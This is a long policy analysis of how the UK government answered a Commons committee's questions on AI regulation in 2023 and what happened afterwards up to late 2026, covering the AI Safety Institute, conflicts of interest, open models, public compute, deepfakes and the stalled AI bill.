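This comparison was partly unfair. The memorandum was still a draft, and it covered the American government's own use of AI, not how regulators should supervise companies. Yet Clark then asked Mian for the British equivalent in the form of "directions to regulators" (Q714). Harris's announcement did concern regulators, but it promised them guidance from an institute that was only just being set up. The right British counterpart to the memorandum was the transparency standard. Clark had a strong case on that point, because the memorandum proposed detailed duties for every agency, while the British standard was voluntary and hardly anyone used it.

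Mian denied that Britain was behind. "On safety, we are moving very quickly," he said (Q712). Clark returned to Clifford's definition and asked whether bias in screening tenants was also a safety issue (Q713). Mian agreed that safety included present harms, which meant that progress on frontier testing answered only part of Clark's question. He again cited the Information Commissioner, who had acted without waiting for instructions, and said the department might have to act if other regulators were less active (Q714).

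The two DSIT witnesses differed in tone on the EU. When Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour member, asked Mian what deficiencies in the EU's approach had led Britain to choose another course, he would not call them deficiencies, and said only that Britain could draw on a wide range of existing regulators (Q706). In December Donelan told Metcalfe that the EU's AI Act was "quite a blunt tool". She said it sorted whole sectors by risk and left little room for differences within them, whereas Britain looked at the context in which people used AI. She also said that the EU's new AI Office would take two to three years to get going (Q781). She warned that the full text of the Act was not yet public, but her description was still misleading, because the Act classifies particular uses, such as software for choosing between job applicants, and so also depends a good deal on context. She was much warmer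 about the American order, calling the two countries' policies complementary and saying they were working "in lockstep" (Q780).

### The AI Safety Institute

The institute was the government's main response to criticism that it was doing too little. Mian gave Butler three reasons for it: companies were rushing to market, they should not be "marking their own homework", and the science of testing models was so new that it needed public money (Q667). The institute's initial £100 million was to last through the next financial year, and the government had promised to keep funding it at that level until the end of the decade (Q669).

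Donelan told the committee that the institute's three functions were to evaluate models, research the risks and exchange information with other countries (Q790). In the institute's founding paper, the department said that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. If its testers found something alarming, they could warn the developer and ministers, but the developer would still decide what to do.

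MPs had trouble establishing whether the institute was ready. Mian said that "in many ways, it is fully up and running" (Q670). Asked again, he said he would not call it fully operational, but listed several senses in which it was (Q671). It had presented early findings at the summit, though other scientists had not yet reviewed much of that work. In December, Long Bailey asked Donelan when the institute would be fully operational and have a management team. Donelan named its chair, Ian Hogarth, and its advisers, who included Bengio and the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, but gave no date (Q782). She said staff had evaluated some existing models and would be able to evaluate the next ones when those were ready (Q783). That was a fairly confident forecast, because the summit statement six weeks earlier had made building the evaluation process in time the institute's first milestone.

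Long Bailey also asked about conflicts of interest. Hogarth had invested in AI companies before taking the unpaid job, and the UK government's notice of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, had said he would sell some of his holdings. Donelan argued that anyone with the right expertise was bound to have some conflicts (Q784). Munby said she had gone through every line of Hogarth's portfolio with him. He had agreed to sell everything related to the institute's work at its value on the day he was appointed, so that he could not profit from anything he did or learned in the post. She said this had cost him a good deal (Q784).

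Munby would not commit to publishing the details. She said that the department did not normally do so and that regular updates on large stakes in private companies could move their prices. The department might release more once the sales were complete, she added (Q785–786). Long Bailey concluded that the committee just had to take her word for it. Munby replied that this was "ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government usually works" (Q787). She had given a Lords committee much the same answer in October, writing that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the arrangements but that it was too commercially sensitive to publish (letter on UK Parliament's website).

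The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later published a summary. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, updated in February 2025, lists four relevant investments, in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth had sold his shares in the first three at their June 2023 value. He still had a holding in Stability AI but had arranged to make no personal gain from it. These safeguards broadly match what Munby had described. But Anthropic was one of the nine companies whose models the institute expected to test, so the committee had good reason to want the list in 2023. Munby's point about moving prices was a stronger reason to wait until the sales were over than to withhold the companies' names.

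### Company influence

The questions about Hogarth reflected a wider concern that a few companies might have too much say over policy. Graham Stringer raised it, citing the committee's visit to the United States in September. He said that most people the members met there had seemed relaxed about AI, except for a group of academics at Harvard and elsewhere, who feared the people in charge of the technology more than the technology itself. They thought that a small number of very clever libertarians with "scant regard for democracy" controlled the companies (Q799).

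Donelan rejected this outright. She said the company leaders she met regularly were uneasy about a "democratic deficit", and had proved it by signing the testing agreement and publishing their safety policies when she asked. She added that academics at Stanford, which she had just visited, took a different view (Q799–800).

Clark doubted that goodwill explained it. "They would say that, wouldn't they?" he said. Companies that lead a market tend to favour rules that make it harder for others to follow, and he asked whether Donelan was aware of that risk (Q803). She said she was. People had raised it with her early in the job, and she had made clear that the government was not "pulling up the drawbridge". It had invited businesses with as few as five employees to the summit, and the safety measures she wanted applied only to frontier AI.

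Clifford had given a fuller version of this defence in November, when Katherine Fletcher worried that small firms could not afford safety checks. He called that "a huge risk" and said it was the reason for testing the underlying models. He said small businesses use models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic rather than spending hundreds of millions of dollars building their own, so they benefit if somebody has already checked those models. He argued that this was not regulatory capture, where an industry comes to control its own regulation, because the burden fell on the largest companies (Q744).

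Clifford's argument is convincing for firms that build products on other people's models. It is less convincing for a company that wants to build a rival model, which was the sort of competitor Clark had in mind. Voluntary, free testing is unlikely to keep such a company out, but compulsory testing might if it were expensive. Donelan's evidence of goodwill does not show whether the companies sincerely wanted oversight or hoped to shape the rules that followed, since either motive would have led them to sign the Bletchley agreement.

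Clark also pointed out that the largest companies had many times more people trying to influence the department than the department had available to respond to them. Donelan said DSIT had recruited from civil society and smaller businesses as well as large companies, and that ministers were careful about how they divided their time (Q805).

People also move from government to the AI companies. In September 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America, and within days he announced that he would give up the chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. A government department had approved his holding both posts. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee asked what checks the department had made. Sunak had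 by then taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. Nobody has accused Clifford of acting improperly, and his taking the job nearly three years later is no evidence that he favoured the company in 2023. But his move does show how hard it is to keep government and the companies apart when so few people have the expertise that both want.

### Open models and public computers

Developers disagreed about open-sourcing models, which means releasing them for anyone to download and adapt. Clifford summarised the two sides for the committee. Supporters say that it lets outsiders see how powerful systems work and stops a few American companies from controlling them. Opponents say that releasing a model with dangerous abilities is "irreversible proliferation", since nobody can take it back (Q666).

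Clark asked Donelan how the government would resolve the debate over open-source models. She thought the debate too binary and said the issue was capability. She would worry more about a model being open if its abilities posed more risk. She said a representative of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, held the same view (Q806). Clark suggested that a government so keen on innovation ought to lean towards openness. Donelan said only that the government was not against open source and saw its benefits for innovation and for spreading power more widely (Q807).

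Her test is sensible, but it only works if somebody applies it before the release. Clifford had said that testers needed to examine the full model before a developer published it (Q664). The government was not yet asking any company for that, and could not have insisted on it. So Donelan's approach depended on the voluntary agreement working well, especially for open models.

Publicly owned computers were another possible check on the largest companies, and a partial answer to the committee's challenge about access to computing power. Donelan told James Davies, a Conservative member of the committee, that a new facility in Cambridge would open within weeks, one in Bristol would open the following summer, and a £900 million supercomputer would follow in Edinburgh (Q791). She said the priority was to get AI into public services, and she did not see the computers as a step towards a state-owned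 language model (Q793).

Clark asked who would be allowed to use the new computers, and whether they would help attract companies such as Google and Microsoft to Britain or help smaller companies compete with them (Q794). Donelan said that the taxpayer would not be paying for Google's computing and that the purpose was to give researchers access. How small businesses would get access was still under discussion. Mian had been more definite in November, when he said the department thought it important to give businesses some access (Q748). Clark asked whether "research" meant academics or small commercial developers, and Donelan said only that the government would publish the details separately from its white paper response (Q797–798). If only academics were given access, the computers would do little to help a small company catch up with the nine companies at Bletchley.

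## What became of the answers after the hearings

### February 2024: money, letters and a promise to look for gaps

The government published its response to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024, more than four months after the original deadline. The five principles still had no legal force, because the government thought a non-statutory approach "currently offers critical adaptability", according to the committee's final report.

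Regulators got more than they had been offered in December. The government announced £10 million to help them develop research and practical tools for dealing with AI. It also wrote to several regulators, asking them to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It issued its first guidance, promised for September 2023, on applying the principles, and said it would set up a steering committee of officials and key regulators. The voluntary standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms, which Clark had criticised in November for producing only six reports, would become compulsory for government departments during 2024.

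Clark's most persistent request, for a gap analysis, also got a better answer. In December Donelan had admitted that the department had not done one as formally as the committee wanted. The government now agreed to work with regulators and other departments to look for gaps in regulators' powers and remits. In the passage the committee later quoted, the government gave no date for this and did not promise to publish the results.

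The response also set out when the government would make binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It would do so only if existing safeguards were inadequate, it had found a targeted remedy, it doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures, and it concluded that existing legal powers could not reduce the risk enough. These conditions were more definite than anything Donelan had told the committee, but outsiders could hardly tell whether they had been met, because only the government and the companies knew how well the voluntary measures were working.

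Clark welcomed most of this in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*. He was pleased that the analysis would go ahead and thought it right to keep legislation under review. He did not repeat the demand for an immediate Bill. Donelan had estimated that a Bill took about a year to pass, and a general election was due within that time.

That afternoon Donelan and Mian appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had just finished its own inquiry into large language models. Donelan told the peers that she did not want to "bind our hands with something that is out of date" by the time it became law (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). But she also said that if the review of regulators found gaps that needed legislation, "we would have to go down that road". This brought her closer to Mian's position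 in November that the case for a law depended on finding a gap.

The peers had as much trouble getting details about resources as Clark's committee had. Baroness Harding asked whether the agencies dealing with disinformation, terrorism and cyber-attacks had received bigger budgets because of AI. Donelan talked about the regulators and the £10 million. "Forgive me, but that sounded like no," Harding replied. The chair, Baroness Stowell, added that the peers had written to ask what resources the central function had for near-term risks, but had received no further information.

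### May 2024: the committee's final report

Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024. The committee finished its report the next day, and Parliament published it on 28 May. The members addressed their recommendations to the next government.

The committee welcomed the gap analysis but pointed out that it had come too late for that Parliament to give regulators any new powers they turned out to need. The committee now wanted the next government to finish the analysis, publish the results and legislate on any gaps as soon as possible after the election.

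The committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient". To support this, it divided the money equally among the 14 regulators that the government had asked to publish plans by the end of April, which gives about £714,000 each. That is roughly 0.0085 per cent of Microsoft's reported annual UK turnover of a little over £8 billion.

The arithmetic is right, but turnover is a poor guide to what a regulator needs, because a regulator can supervise a company without matching its sales. The number of staff the money could pay for is a better guide. At £100,000 a year for each specialist, including overheads, £714,000 would pay for about seven people for one year, and Ofcom alone already had about 50. The AI Safety Institute had started with £100 million, ten times what the 14 regulators were to share. The committee's conclusion was reasonable on either comparison.

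The committee suggested that the next government consider a levy on industry as well as more public money. A levy alone would not have been enough for Ofcom, which already charged fees to the companies it regulated. The Treasury capped Ofcom's spending and would also have had to raise that cap.

The committee asked for less on legislation than it had the previous summer. It no longer called for an immediate Bill and said that the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if regulators, existing laws and voluntary commitments proved inadequate. This was close to the government's own position, except that the committee wanted Parliament to be able to check whether a law was needed. It asked ministers to say what would trigger a law, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, and to report every three months on whether AI had reached that point. Quarterly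 reports would have dealt with the main weakness of the February conditions.

Officials may already have been moving in that direction. The committee cited an April Financial Times report that they had begun drafting legislation on large language models. Four months earlier, Donelan had told Clark that there would be no Bill in that session.

The committee was most worried about pre-deployment testing. Politico had reported in April that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet. Donelan had not confirmed in the Commons which unreleased models the institute would test. In May the institute published results for five models, all already available to the public.

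The committee said it did not know whether the Politico report was true. It asked the government to list the models that the institute had tested before release, what it had found, and whether the developers had made changes or refused to. It also asked the government to name any company that had denied access and give its reasons. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Clark called on the next government to "publicly name" developers that did not submit their models. Naming was probably the strongest sanction available, because the companies could abandon the agreement at any time, as Clifford had told the committee.

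### Deepfakes in the July election

Donelan had told Clark that she expected "robust mechanisms" against deepfakes to be in place by the general election. In February she told the Communications and Digital Committee that a taskforce led by the Home Office was still "working up potential solutions" and that there was no "silver bullet". The election took place on 4 July. Dawes had been right that Ofcom's new tools would arrive too late for it, as the regulator's first codes under the Online Safety Act did not take effect until March 2025.

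The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, counted 16 cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the campaign. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), it found no evidence that they meaningfully affected the outcome, although some led to online abuse of the candidates they showed.

This is good evidence that the danger was smaller than many MPs had feared, but weak evidence that Donelan's mechanisms worked. People may have made few persuasive fakes, or voters may not have believed them. Labour also won by a very large majority, so a fake would have had to change many more votes to change the result than in a closer election.

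### Washington and Brussels

In November 2023 Clark told Mian that Britain looked "very much behind" the United States. By the following May his committee was less impressed with the American approach. The summary of its final report listed as a drawback that President Biden's executive order imposed requirements only on federal bodies. A later chapter of the same report shows that this was not quite right. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to impose testing and reporting requirements on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

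President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Some of what Clark had admired outlasted it. In March 2024, the White House budget office had issued the final version of its memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 but still required agencies to have chief AI officers.

Clark was right that the US government was doing more in late 2023, but a new president could cancel much of it with a signature. If anything, this supports Clark's case for a Bill over Donelan's case against one, since a later British government would have needed Parliament's agreement to repeal an Act.

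Donelan's criticisms of the EU have held up better. She said its AI Office would take two to three years to get going. The European Commission set the office up in January 2024, and it was still recruiting its first staff that spring. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not fine the developers of those models until August 2026, about two and a half years after it set up the office. That is within Donelan's estimate. But she was comparing the office with a British institute that had no powers of enforcement, and it takes longer to prepare to enforce a law than to start testing models by agreement.

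Donelan had also warned that legislating too early risked getting the law wrong. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, were due to apply from August 2026. Days before that date, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The delay supports Donelan's general point, because the EU had written detailed obligations for companies and then decided not to apply them on time. But there had also been signs that the authorities were not ready. In its final report, Clark's committee noted that European regulators were unevenly prepared and that some people called enforcement "a tall order". The British government's approach also depended on its regulators' capacity. The delay does not count against the one-clause Bill that Clark had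 put to Donelan, because that Bill would have placed no duties on companies.

### What the institute was able to test

Donelan assured the committee in December 2023 that the institute would be able to evaluate the next models when they were ready. She told the Communications and Digital Committee in February that testing had begun, but would not say which models because some of the information was commercially sensitive.

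The Bletchley agreement took about a year to produce public evidence of the pre-release testing that Clifford had described. At the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published findings from their tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each within a month of the model's release. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

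The AI Security Institute's recent work on hacking shows how much its expertise has grown. It tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a simulated small, weakly defended company network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

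On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the Zero Energy simulation in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The simulation had no security team trying to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the results do not show that the models could do the same to a well-defended company.

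*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were also switched off. Clifford had told the committee that governments would get the same form of access as the public. Ordinary users cannot switch off a model's safeguards, so in this case the institute had better access than he had described.

That access was not secure, however. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the government had been working for the previous few weeks with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said the talks had run from a meeting of developers that the King hosted in Scotland to the United Nations in New York (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The institute, which by then had more than 100 technical specialists, was evaluating the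 latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan did not say whether it had begun evaluating that model before Google released it.

Donelan was right that the institute would have the expertise to test new models, but too confident that the companies would provide them. The new Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary co-operation did not guarantee that the institute would get access to new models before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act if the institute and a developer disagreed about whether a model was safe.

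### The law that Labour promised

Labour went into the 2024 election promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Unlike the due-regard duty, this would have applied directly to developers. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but its list of bills did not include one on AI.

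Peter Kyle, then Science Secretary, said in November 2024 that a Bill the following year would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make the institute more independent of ministers. The government did not introduce the Bill. It did legislate more narrowly in 2025, against creating sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent. Clark's committee had warned that if ministers missed their chance in November 2023, an AI law was unlikely before late 2025. A year after that date, Britain still had no general AI law, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that it had no "legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance".

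In autumn 2026 ministers gave differing signals about whether that would change. In September a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The spokesperson was more cautious than Mian, who had said in 2023 that the department had seen no evidence of missing powers.

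Narayan was less keen. He said at Labour's annual conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that could outmanoeuvre human control, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but no law forbids training frontier models as such. Narayan's argument also left out the fact that British people and businesses mostly use models built abroad.

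On 12 October Narayan sounded more willing, saying in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary." The government was considering additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and water and was then in the House of Lords. The additions might deal with reporting AI incidents and near misses, and the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Narayan's statement to MPs that day did not mention the due-regard duty.

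According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government then proposed a clause for that Bill which would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith says ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their products. If this is correct, the clause would go well beyond anything Donelan or Clark discussed in 2023.

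Yet on 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models, and said that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also worried that the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

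Someone could support the clause that Smith described and still oppose the duty that Reynolds rejected, because ministers can hold a power without using it. But a company that would leave Britain over compulsory tests might also object to a law that let ministers order such tests.

Reynolds's reason, that companies might keep their models out of Britain, was new. Neither Donelan nor Mian had suggested it to Clark's committee. The institute's difficulty getting access to models makes the fear credible, but it also shows the risk of relying on goodwill, since companies can withhold models from the institute even when no law provokes them.

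Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the new committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and manage serious risks, wherever the developers are based. But Britain is a much smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving.
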